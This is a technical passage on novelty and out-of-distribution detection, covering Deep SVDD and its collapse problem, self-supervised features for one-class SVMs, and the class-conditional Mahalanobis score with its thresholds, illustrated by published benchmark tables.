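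The approximation works best with wide kernels. The standard error of each estimated similarity is (1 − k²)/√(2R), or about 0.022 for R = 1,000 when k is small. This error is tolerable when typical similarities are 0.135, as they are under the scikit-learn default for standardized, independent features. With a γ five times larger, typical similarities would be about 0.00004, far smaller than the error. Summing over many support vectors removes only part of that error.

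Nguyen and Vien name the Nyström method as the other main approximation. It selects m landmark examples from the training set and represents every input by its similarities to them. For 50,000 images and 1,000 landmarks, the number of similarities to compute falls from 2.5 billion to about 50 million. Because the landmarks come from the training data, the approximation adapts to where the features lie, whereas random Fourier features are drawn without using that data. Nguyen and Vien preferred random features because they have lower complexity and don't have to be fitted first.

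## Training the features for a one-class detector

A one-class SVM with an RBF kernel does not change its input features, so tuning ν and γ cannot recover information that the features lack. Another approach is to train the network to produce features suited to one-class detection. This is especially relevant when all the familiar data belong to a single class, because training an ordinary classifier requires at least two classes.

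The phrase "deep one-class SVM" can refer to two designs, which *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) calls "mixed" and "fully deep". A mixed method learns the features first and then fits a classical detector, such as a kernel SVM, to them. In a fully deep method, the objective that trains the network also defines the novelty score. The paper's own method, Deep SVDD, is fully deep and has no kernel or support vectors.

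### Deep SVDD

Ordinary SVDD looks for the smallest ball around features whose positions are already fixed. Deep SVDD fixes the ball's center c and moves the features towards it. If θ stands for all the network's weights and h_θ(x) for its output vector, the simpler of its two versions is:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ‖h_θ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/2)‖θ‖² over θ.

The first term pulls the training features towards the center c, and the second, called weight decay, discourages large weights. The novelty score is S(x) = ‖h_θ(x) − c‖². The idea is that the network can bring varied familiar images close to c only by extracting what they have in common, so an image that lacks it should land farther away.

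The other version, called soft-boundary Deep SVDD, keeps the radius R and the parameter ν:

minimize R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖h_θ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²) + (η/2)‖θ‖² over θ and R.

Training alternates between updating the weights for a few passes through the data and solving for R. As with the kernel methods, at most a fraction ν of the training examples ends up outside the ball.

Deep SVDD avoids the kernel matrix, so the computation for one pass through the data grows only in proportion to n. The finished detector consists of the network, the center and, in the soft-boundary version, the radius. Unlike the SVM problem, the training problem is not convex, so training may stop at a local minimum.

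### Hypersphere collapse

A network that maps every input to c makes the first term zero. It also gives every input, familiar or novel, a score of zero, so its AUROC is 50%. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that three design choices allow it:

- **A trainable center.** A network whose weights are all zero produces the same output c₀ for every input. If training can also move the center to c₀, the whole objective drops to zero, including the weight decay.
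- **Bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output. With the weights of one layer at zero, the biases can produce the center c whatever the input is.
- **Bounded activation functions.** A sigmoid unit, whose output cannot exceed 1, stays close to 1 for all inputs if it has a large weight on a feature that is always positive. The next layer can then use it as a bias.

Ruff and colleagues therefore fix the center c before Deep SVDD training starts, at the network's average output on some training data. In their experiments, they initialize the network with weights from a pretrained autoencoder. They also remove every bias term and use variants of the ReLU, which have no upper bound.

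A network with a single weight shows the effect of a bias. Suppose the familiar inputs are 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the center is 1, and weight decay is negligible. A network that computes wx + b can reach zero loss with w = 0 and b = 1, but then the inputs 1 and 2 both get a score of zero. Without b, the best weight is w = 0.974. The loss rises to 0.026, but the scores are 0.0007 for the input 1 and 0.90 for the input 2, so the detector can distinguish them.

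These constraints do not guarantee that the network will avoid collapsing to a constant function. In *Meta Learning for Few-Shot One-class Classification*, Dahia and Pamplona Segundo (2020) point out that Ruff and colleagues prove that biases and certain activations permit a constant function, but not that networks without them can never learn one. For example, if one pixel has the same nonzero value in every familiar image, the network can ignore all other pixels and use that one as a bias. Dahia and Pamplona Segundo also note that a collapsed network achieves the best possible loss, so the loss on held-out familiar data can't be used to decide when to stop training or which settings to choose.

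Other methods change the objective instead of the architecture. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two additions to the objective that allow biases and bounded activations again. One injects noise and adds a standard classification loss, and the other adds a penalty when feature variance within a batch falls below a threshold.

Perera and Patel (2018), in *Learning Deep Features for One-Class Classification*, fine-tune a pretrained network with two losses. The compactness loss is the variance of the familiar class's features within a batch. The descriptiveness loss measures how well the features classify a second, labeled dataset, which need not be related to the task. A network that gave every input the same features would have zero compactness loss, but it would classify the second dataset badly. When Perera and Patel fine-tuned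 a network on pictures of normal chairs without the descriptiveness loss, the features of normal and abnormal chairs ended up at the same point.

Collapse remains a common criticism of Deep SVDD. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists it first among the method's faults, and adds that estimating the center and radius heuristically does not give an optimal solution of the model.

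Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by treating each class of a dataset in turn as familiar and the other nine as novel. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the simpler version averaged 94.8% AUROC, against 91.3% for a kernel SVM fitted to compressed pixels. On CIFAR-10, both averaged 64.8%. The SVM had a small advantage because its kernel width was chosen by performance on a tenth of the test images. Even so, the CIFAR-10 result is weak for a method meant to learn better features. With birds as the familiar class, Deep SVDD scored 50.8%, close to chance.

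### An SVM trained together with an autoencoder

Nguyen and Vien keep the SVM objective and train the features with it. Their autoencoder compresses an input x into a short vector h and reconstructs it as x′. A random Fourier map z then takes h to the vector z(h), the input to a linear one-class SVM. The joint objective is:

minimize αL(x, x′) + ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ρ − w·z(hᵢ)),

where L is the reconstruction error and α sets its importance. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder, w and ρ at the same time, with n now standing for the batch size.

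The SVM part of this objective favors collapse, as Deep SVDD does. Every z(h) has length 1, so the plane can be at most a distance of 1 from the origin, and the SVM terms cannot fall below −½. They reach that minimum when all training features coincide. The reconstruction error discourages collapse because a decoder cannot rebuild different inputs from the same vector. Nguyen and Vien give reconstruction a large weight by setting α to 1,000 on five of their six datasets.

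They compared joint training with an RBF one-class SVM on the raw inputs and with an SVM fitted afterwards to a separately trained autoencoder of the same design. The AUROCs on the five real datasets were:

| Dataset | SVM on raw inputs | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForestCover (land cover) | 93.0% | 79.0% | 94.9% |
| Shuttle (sensor readings) | 93.4% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
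| KDDCup99 (network traffic) | 88.8% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| USPS (digits) | 97.5% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| MNIST (digits) | 83.0% | 79.6% | 81.2% |

Joint training outperformed separate training on all five datasets, but the comparison favored joint training because Nguyen and Vien limited the separate autoencoder to the same number of training passes. On four of them, the separate autoencoder's features did worse than the raw inputs. Training it longer might have narrowed the gap with joint training. On MNIST, joint training also did worse than the raw pixels until Nguyen and Vien switched to a convolutional autoencoder, which reached 85.6%.

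### Learning the features first

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, returned to the mixed design. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a network on the familiar class by self-supervision, which means giving it a task whose answers come from the images themselves.
2. Fit an RBF one-class SVM or a kernel density estimate to the resulting features, scaled to unit length.

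One self-supervised task is rotation prediction, in which the network predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Another is contrastive learning, in which it has to match two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops or colorings, and distinguish them from versions of other images.

During the first stage, a small network called a projection head sits on top of the feature extractor, and the training loss applies to the head's output. Sohn and colleagues discard the head before the second stage because the layers nearest the loss specialize in the artificial task and lose other information about the image. In their experiments, making the head deeper improved the features below it but worsened the head's own output.

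Separating the stages also removes the direct pressure towards collapse, because a network that gave every image the same features could not predict rotations or recognize matching pairs.

### The problem with evenly spread features

For one image in a batch of M, let u be the head's output for one altered version, u⁺ its output for another version of the same image, and v₁, …, v_{M−1} its outputs for the other images. All these vectors have length 1. The contrastive loss is

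−log [exp(u·u⁺/τ) / (exp(u·u⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(u·vᵢ/τ))],

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. It falls when u moves towards u⁺ and away from every vᵢ.

In one-class training, those other images all belong to the familiar class, so the loss pushes members of that class apart, whereas Deep SVDD pulls them together. For large M, the denominator is smallest when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. An even spread helps with telling many classes apart later, but it also means that a novel image always has familiar neighbors. If the spread were perfectly even, the kernel sum would be the same at every point on the sphere, and both a one-class SVM and a density estimate would perform at chance.

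Sohn and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10. With large batches, the head's output was almost evenly spread, and an SVM fitted to it did only slightly better than chance. Across models, the distance from an even spread correlated with AUROC at 0.91. Discarding the head and using a smaller batch both help. They tried batch sizes from 8 to 512, and 32 worked best because very small batches gave the network too little to learn from.

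Distribution augmentation adds copies of the training images rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the network to distinguish each copy from the original, as if it were a separate image. The rotated copies take up part of the sphere on which the features lie, so the upright images can occupy a smaller region, which is easier for a detector to enclose.

Two further experiments suggest that the rotated copies do more than act as artificial novel examples. Adding only mirror images, which look like familiar images, still raised the CIFAR-10 score from 89.0% to 90.7%. When Sohn and colleagues rotated the CIFAR-10 images at random, so that orientation no longer made an image unusual, the augmented contrastive features still had an AUROC of 92.4%, while rotation prediction fell to 60.7%.

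### Results on five datasets

Each experiment treats one class as familiar and the rest of the dataset as novel. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Cat-vs-Dog, and CelebA, where faces without glasses are familiar and faces with glasses are novel. Every column of the table except the last gives AUROCs for the RBF one-class SVM. Each dataset counts toward the means in proportion to its number of classes, so CIFAR-100 contributes nearly half.

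| Features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | Cat-vs-Dog | CelebA | SVM mean | Density mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ResNet-18 | 61.2 | 59.6 | 89.8 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 80.0 | 83.7 | 91.8 | 74.5 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| Rotation prediction | 90.8 | 82.8 | 94.6 | 83.7 | 65.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| Contrastive | 89.0 | 82.4 | 93.9 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
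| Contrastive, augmented | 92.5 | 86.5 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the ImageNet features with augmented contrastive ones raises the SVM's AUROC from 80.0% to 92.5%, even though the contrastive network is smaller and was trained on only 5,000 images of one class. The gain is much smaller on CIFAR-100 and CelebA, and without augmentation the contrastive features are slightly worse than the ImageNet ones on CIFAR-100. Fashion-MNIST is a weak test of feature learning, since even an untrained network reaches 89.8%.

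The 92.5% is also far above the 64.8% that Deep SVDD averaged in the same one-class design. That gap can't be attributed to the objective alone, because Ruff and colleagues used a much smaller network and trained it with the Deep SVDD objective for 250 passes, while Sohn and colleagues trained theirs for 2,048.

The SVM and the density estimate perform almost equally well on most of these features, so the choice of features matters much more than the choice of detector. The two perform similarly partly because Sohn and colleagues gave them the same γ and left ν at scikit-learn's default of 0.5, which is high enough to keep the SVM's score fairly close to a density estimate.

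Other choices of detector made a larger difference. Replacing the SVM's RBF kernel with a linear one lowered its mean from 84.0% to 70.9% on the ImageNet features and from 89.9% to 86.7% on the augmented contrastive ones. A single Gaussian fitted to the augmented features, with inputs ranked by Mahalanobis distance, did about as well as the RBF detectors overall and better on CelebA, where it scored 90.6%.

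Dahia and Pamplona Segundo found a similar pattern with a network trained on many labeled classes to recognize a new class from five examples. They compared SVDD with a ball centered on the average of the five feature vectors. On small photographs from CIFAR-100, using the average gave 67.7% accuracy and SVDD gave 65.0%. On handwritten characters, both gave between 94% and 95%.

### Kernel width and other settings

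Sohn and colleagues write that they made the kernel width ten times smaller than the default. Their appendix gives γ = 10/(D × V), which is ten times scikit-learn's default γ and so narrows the kernel. For unit-length features, the default is at least 1, so their γ was at least 10. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.9 then have a kernel value of at most 0.135, and two at right angles have a value of practically zero. A test image's score therefore depends almost entirely on training images whose features point in nearly the same direction as its own. On NovelCraft, the best γ was far below the default, so a multiplier that works well for one set of features may work poorly for another.

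Sohn and colleagues chose the learning rate, head depth, temperature and batch size through a search that used 500 familiar and 500 novel CIFAR-10 images, so the CIFAR-10 results had some help from labeled novel data. They kept the same settings for the other four datasets, which makes those results a fairer test.

They also contaminated the training set with unlabeled novel images, at rates from 0.5% to 10%, and performance fell for every detector. At high rates it fell more for the RBF-kernel detectors than for a linear SVM or a Gaussian, because RBF-kernel detectors rely on local neighborhoods. When only the feature-learning data was contaminated and the SVM was trained on a clean set of as few as 50 images, the contrastive features improved with more novel images, because the network had already learned to tell some of them from familiar ones.

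### Large pretrained encoders

When these experiments were run, the standard pretrained alternative was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Much larger encoders are now available, and recent work often uses them unchanged instead of training features on the familiar data.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted two detectors to features from DINOv3, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabeled images. One was a Mahalanobis score without class labels, and the other used a small diffusion model to examine the local shape of the feature distribution. With 200 ImageNet classes as familiar data and two near-OOD datasets, the average AUROCs were:

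| DINOv3 encoder | Mahalanobis | Diffusion-based | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.7% | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| Base | 79.7% | 83.4% | 3.7 points |
| Large | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.5 points |

The larger encoder improved both detectors and nearly eliminated the difference between them. This extends the earlier finding that features matter more than the detector, but the numbers are not comparable with those of Sohn and colleagues because the familiar data here cover many classes at once and neither detector is an SVM.

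Research on detecting defects in images also suggests that the encoder matters. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports image-level AUROCs above 98% with nearly all the pretrained encoders it compares. Detection performance correlated strongly with the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each encoder's features (R² = 0.91), so this accuracy could be used to choose an encoder without any novel examples.

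Better features do not always make a one-class SVM competitive. *NetVAD* (2026), on detecting intrusions in network traffic, compares an SVM trained on raw traffic statistics with one trained on features from a pretrained model. The pretrained features raised macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, from 45.8% to 61.2% on one dataset and from 0.18% to 33.9% on another. Both scores were still well below those of an isolation forest, which separates points by random splits. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold, so a badly placed boundary may account for some of the gap. The SVM also had only 25,000 training examples, because fitting it to all the normal traffic would have taken too much computation.

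## The class-conditional Mahalanobis score

The class-conditional Mahalanobis score, from a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues, measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, scaled by the features' covariance. It uses the training images' class labels, which a one-class SVM ignores by treating all the familiar features as one group. Fitting the score requires computing the class averages and the covariance matrix, then inverting that matrix, and there is no kernel width to choose.

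### Gaussian classes and the softmax function

The derivation starts from a model of the features. Class c occurs with probability β_c, and its feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ. (Σ without an index stands for this matrix, and Σ with an index for a sum.) The means differ between classes, but all classes share one covariance. Up to a constant, the density of class c at a feature vector h is exp(−½d_c(h)), where

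d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c)

is the squared Mahalanobis distance from h to the class mean. Multiplying it out gives

d_c(h) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given h is β_c exp(−½d_c(h)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels, which leaves

P(c | h) = exp(w_c·h + b_c) / Σₖ exp(w_k·h + b_k),

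with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c.

This is a linear layer followed by a softmax, as at the end of an ordinary classifier. The cancellation depends on the classes sharing a covariance matrix. If each had its own, the logits would contain squares and products of the features, which a linear layer cannot produce.

### Why a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian features

Lee and colleagues conclude only that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution. The converse of the derivation is false. If feature vectors from any distribution, Gaussian or not, are given random labels drawn with the softmax layer's probabilities, no classifier can predict the labels from those vectors better than the softmax layer does.

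For example, suppose a network has one feature h and two equally common classes, A and B. In one version, the density of A is proportional to eʰ and that of B to e⁻ʰ for h between −1 and 1, and both are zero elsewhere. In another, A and B are Gaussian with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. In both versions, the probability of A is eʰ/(eʰ + e⁻ʰ) wherever the densities are nonzero, so the same softmax layer is optimal. But h = 2 is impossible in the first version and only one standard deviation from A's mean in the second. A novelty score depends on the class densities, and training a softmax layer constrains only their ratios.

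Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, note that the 2018 paper supports the Gaussian assumption with experiments but does not prove it. In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this classifier was right 94.1% of the time, against 93.6% for the softmax layer. On ImageNet it was less accurate than the softmax layer, with 63.3% against 68.7% using a ResNet-18 and 73.5% against 75.7% using a ResNet-101.

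These accuracies show that the means and the shared covariance retain most of the class information. They are weak evidence that the features are Gaussian, because the difference between an input's distances to two classes is linear in h. The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which grows when an input moves away from all the classes, cancels in this difference too.

The shared covariance is also doubtful. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) calls it implausible because a softmax layer compares features by inner products, which depend largely on direction. The features of each class therefore tend to stretch along their own ray from the origin, and classes on different rays need different covariance matrices. The score can still be useful if the model is wrong, because detection only requires novel inputs to lie farther away than familiar ones.

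### Fitting and scoring

With N training images, of which N_c belong to class c, the estimates are

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i: yᵢ=c} hᵢ

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i: yᵢ=c} (hᵢ − μ_c)(hᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ,

where yᵢ is the label of image i. Each training feature contributes its deviation from its own class mean, so the distances between classes do not enter Σ. The novelty score is the smallest of the distances:

S(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h(x) − μ_c).

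Because the covariance is shared, the class with the smallest distance is also the one under which the features have the highest density.

Fitting follows the post-hoc recipe, with three computations on the stored features:

1. Average the features of each class to get the means.
2. Subtract from each feature vector its own class mean, and average the products to get Σ.
3. Invert Σ.

To score an input, the detector computes the distance from its features to every class mean and keeps the smallest.

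For a ResNet with 512 features and ten classes, the detector stores 5,120 numbers for the means and 262,144 for the matrix. At four bytes per number, this takes about 1 megabyte, regardless of the number of training images. A one-class SVM has to store its support vectors, whose number usually grows with the training set.

Adding a new class does not require retraining the network. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance, then update Σ as a weighted average that counts each of the K old classes and the new one equally.

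If Σ is invertible, the average squared distance of the training features from their own class means is exactly D, the number of features, whether or not the features are Gaussian. This gives a simple check on an implementation. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, a widely available implementation, fails the check because it does not divide the sum of products by N and because it halves the distances. Its scores are about 2N times smaller than S. With 50,000 training images and 512 features, the average would be about 0.005 instead of 512. The order of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold meant for S would accept practically every input.

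### The score as a sum over eigenvectors

A covariance matrix has D perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors u₁, …, u_D, along which the deviations are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue vⱼ is the variance along uⱼ. In these coordinates, as Kamoi and Kobayashi write it, the distance is a plain sum:

d_c(h) = Σⱼ yⱼ²/vⱼ, where yⱼ = uⱼ·(h − μ_c).

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations by which the input departs from the class mean in one direction.

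Directions in which familiar data hardly vary can therefore dominate the score, and their small variances are also the hardest to estimate accurately. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the sum for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using the house numbers of SVHN as novel data. The nine directions with the largest variance, which hold about 70% of the total, gave an AUROC of 88.1% on their own. The other 503 gave 94.1%, slightly more than the 93.9% from the full sum.

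### An example with two classes

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means (0, 0) and (4, 0) and shared covariance diag(4, 0.25). The eigenvectors of the covariance lie along the two feature axes, and the standard deviations along them are 2 and 0.5.

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the nearest mean. The first is one standard deviation from both class means, so its score is 2²/4 = 1. The second is four standard deviations from the mean (0, 0), so its distance to that class is 2²/0.25 = 16. Its distance to the other class is 4²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 20, so its score is the smaller distance, 16.

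The derivation above also gives the softmax layer for these classes. The logit of the first class is always 0, and that of the second is h₁ − 2, where h₁ is the first feature, so the second feature does not affect the softmax output.

| Point | Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Mahalanobis score | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 88% |
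| (−6, 0) | 6 | 9 | 99.97% |

Softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis score rank the three points differently. The point (2, 0) is ambiguous between the classes, but familiar inputs often fall near it. Softmax confidence would still be 88% at (0, 200), because it does not depend on the direction in which that point is unusual.

### Input perturbation

The 2018 paper adds two techniques to this plain score. The first alters the test image slightly before scoring it:

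x̂ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ d_ĉ(h(x))),

where ĉ is the nearest class and ε is a small step. The gradient ∇ₓ shows how the distance responds to each pixel. Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up or down, in the direction that brings the features closer to the mean of class ĉ. The detector then scores x̂ instead of x.

This perturbation makes every image appear more familiar, so it helps only if the effect is larger for familiar images than for novel ones. For a small ε, the distance falls by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, so the gap between familiar and novel images widens when the familiar ones have larger gradients. Lee and colleagues report that the perturbation improves separation in their experiments. They selected ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

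The technique resembles one in ODIN, an earlier detector that divides the logits by a constant before applying the softmax and perturbs the image to raise the top probability. The technique requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for each test image. pytorch-ood offers it as a separate detector, with ε = 0.002 by default.

### A weighted sum over layers

The second technique also uses layers before the penultimate one. Early layers keep details that the network later discards, and some novel images differ from familiar ones mainly in such details. In a convolutional network, an intermediate layer produces a grid of values for each channel. Lee and colleagues average each grid to a single number, which gives one vector per layer for each image. They then fit separate means and a covariance to each layer's vectors.

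Each layer ℓ then has a score S_ℓ(x), and the final score is the weighted sum Σ_ℓ α_ℓ S_ℓ(x). The weights α_ℓ come from a logistic regression trained to separate familiar validation images from novel ones. A layer that doesn't help separate them should get a weight near zero.

Many recent papers leave out both additions. *MahaVar* (2026) and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) both describe the Mahalanobis detector as using the smallest distance to a class mean, usually on penultimate-layer features. A Mahalanobis result in a recent benchmark is therefore not comparable with the best results from 2018.

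### What the two additions contributed

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each technique on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using SVHN as the novel data. The table gives the share of novel images caught when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | Novel images caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.5% | 93.9% |
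| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain score beats softmax confidence by 22 points but trails ODIN by 32. Either addition alone closes that gap, and their benefits overlap, since using both gains only about 4 or 5 points over using one.

The plain score requires only the training data, but the additions also require tuning. Lee and colleagues tuned ε and the layer weights on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same novel dataset that they later used for testing, though the test images themselves were different. ODIN had the same advantage. For users without such images, the 54.5% is a better guide to what to expect from this network.

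### Tuning without the novel dataset

Lee and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the experiments with adversarial examples in place of the novel images. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make the network misclassify it, and anyone can produce one from familiar data. The results below are for the ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

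| Familiar | Novel | Mahalanobis, tuned on novel images | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial examples | ODIN, tuned on novel images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 45.6% |

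With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and LSUN as novel data, the share of novel images detected fell from 90.9% to 56.6%. But with a DenseNet, another convolutional architecture, the share was 91.4% on the same datasets with either kind of tuning.

The paper states that the Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial examples outperforms even ODIN tuned on novel images. This holds for 15 of the 18 combinations of network and datasets, and the three exceptions all have SVHN as the novel dataset.

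Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the full method on one set of novel images and tested it on another. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on SVHN gave an AUROC of 43.4% on LSUN, worse than chance, compared with 98.2% after tuning on LSUN itself. Tuning on Tiny ImageNet gave 98.4% on LSUN. This may be because Tiny ImageNet and LSUN both consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so both may contain similar traces of the resizing.

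Krumpl and colleagues found the same sensitivity in newer benchmarks. They fitted weights to the four main blocks of a ResNet, using one novel dataset at a time. The early blocks received the most weight on the medical benchmark MIDOG, the middle blocks on PhaKIR, which is also medical, and the later blocks on ImageNet. The weights also differed between SSB-Hard and NINCO, two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet, although the familiar data and the network were the same.

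An unweighted sum of the layers' scores avoids the tuning. Rippel and colleagues used one to find defects in photographs of industrial products, with features from EfficientNet-B4, a pretrained convolutional network. The sum reached an AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 96.7% for the best single layer, but identifying that layer required labeled defects.

### Adversarial examples

Lee and colleagues also used the score to detect adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, it reached an AUROC of 95.8% against the attack they considered arguably the most effective, while the best earlier detector reached 82.2%. When they tuned it on a simpler attack, it still reached 93.9%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because an adversary who knows the detector can defeat it.

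### Thresholds from the chi-square distribution

If the features of a class really are Gaussian, the threshold follows from theory. Each term yⱼ²/vⱼ is then the square of an independent standard normal variable, and the sum of D such squares has a chi-square distribution with D degrees of freedom. For a false alarm rate of α, the threshold is

λ = F_D⁻¹(1 − α),

where F_D is the cumulative distribution function of that distribution. For 512 features and α = 5%, λ is about 566, not far above the mean of 512. Since the score is the smallest distance over all classes, it can't exceed the distance to the input's own class, and the actual false alarm rate would be at most 5%.

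Rippel and colleagues tested this rule on MVTec AD, a dataset of industrial products and materials in 15 categories. For each category, they fitted a single Gaussian to features of defect-free images, taken from an intermediate layer of two networks, EfficientNet-B0 and the larger EfficientNet-B4. They then compared the intended false alarm rate with the actual rate on test images.

| Intended false alarms | Actual, EfficientNet-B0 | Actual, EfficientNet-B4 |
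|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 30.4% | 66.1% |
| 4.6% | 19.3% | 56.0% |
| 0.3% | 13.5% | 44.7% |

Even these figures depended on enlarging the small training sets with altered copies of the images. Without the copies, B0 flagged 99.8% of the defect-free images at the 0.3% setting. B4 had a higher AUROC than B0 (97.1% against 93.2%), but its false alarm rates were much further from the target.

Rippel and colleagues attribute the mismatch to an unreliable covariance estimate, caused by having too few images for so many features. That may not fully explain it. B0's false alarm rate is almost exactly right at a target of 31.7% but about 45 times too high at a target of 0.3%. This could mean that the features have heavier tails than a Gaussian, or that the fit is very poor in a few categories. Either way, the chi-square threshold failed at the low false alarm rates that most users want.

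### Thresholds from held-out familiar data

The usual alternative is to set λ at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out familiar images, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The resulting false alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out images and about 0.2 points with 10,000.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the familiar data, and the rates for individual classes can be far from it. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) showed this for detectors based on logits, and the reasoning applies to any score whose distribution differs between classes. Suppose two classes are equally common and have false alarm rates of 1% and 9%. The overall rate is 5%. If the second class later makes up 90% of the familiar inputs, the overall rate rises to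 8.2%, even though the images within each class look the same as before.

A change in the mix of classes is called label shift. When Guarrera and colleagues simulated it for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the overall false alarm rate changed by about 1 percentage point. They point out that even this small a change matters when nearly all inputs are familiar. Among 9,900 familiar inputs, an increase of 1 percentage point adds about 99 false alarms.

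### A separate threshold for each class

Guarrera and colleagues propose setting a threshold λ_c for each class, using the held-out images that the network assigns to class c. The score of a new input is then compared with the threshold for its predicted class. Each class gets roughly the same false alarm rate, so label shift has little effect on the overall rate. Using per-class thresholds can also change which of two inputs ranks as more novel, unlike adjusting a single threshold, because it amounts to comparing S(x) − λ_c instead of S(x).

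*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to microscope images of mouse liver. The system labels each pixel as healthy tissue, a known kind of lesion or something novel. The novel test data were dying single cells (apoptosis) and staining or processing artifacts. Only the dying cells resemble any of the known lesions.

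They fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, and scaled its features to unit length. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of the predicted class instead of the nearest class mean, so each threshold applies to distances from a single mean. They set the thresholds on the combined training and validation data.

A single threshold was a poor fit for these data. Healthy tissue made up about 74% of the labeled pixels in the training and validation sets, so it largely determined the overall percentile, while the scores of several lesion types were much more spread out.

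| Error on the test set | Single threshold | Threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Known lesion flagged as novel | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| Novel tissue taken for a known lesion | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| Novel tissue taken for healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Healthy tissue taken for a lesion or novel | 0.32% | 0.35% |

Separate thresholds prevented most false alarms on known lesions, but the system then misclassified far more novel tissue as known lesions. Graf and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because known lesions are likely to be more common in practice, and because a pathologist would still examine tissue with either label. The single threshold would be better when misclassifying a novel input as a known class is the more serious error.

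Part of the difference comes from how strict the thresholds were. For each method, Graf and colleagues considered the accepted shares that missed at most 0.25% of the lesions in the validation set and chose the one with the fewest false alarms on healthy tissue. The resulting single threshold accepted 98.6% of all familiar pixels, while the class thresholds accepted 99.6% of each class. A single threshold at 99.6% would also have flagged fewer known lesions and accepted more novel tissue.

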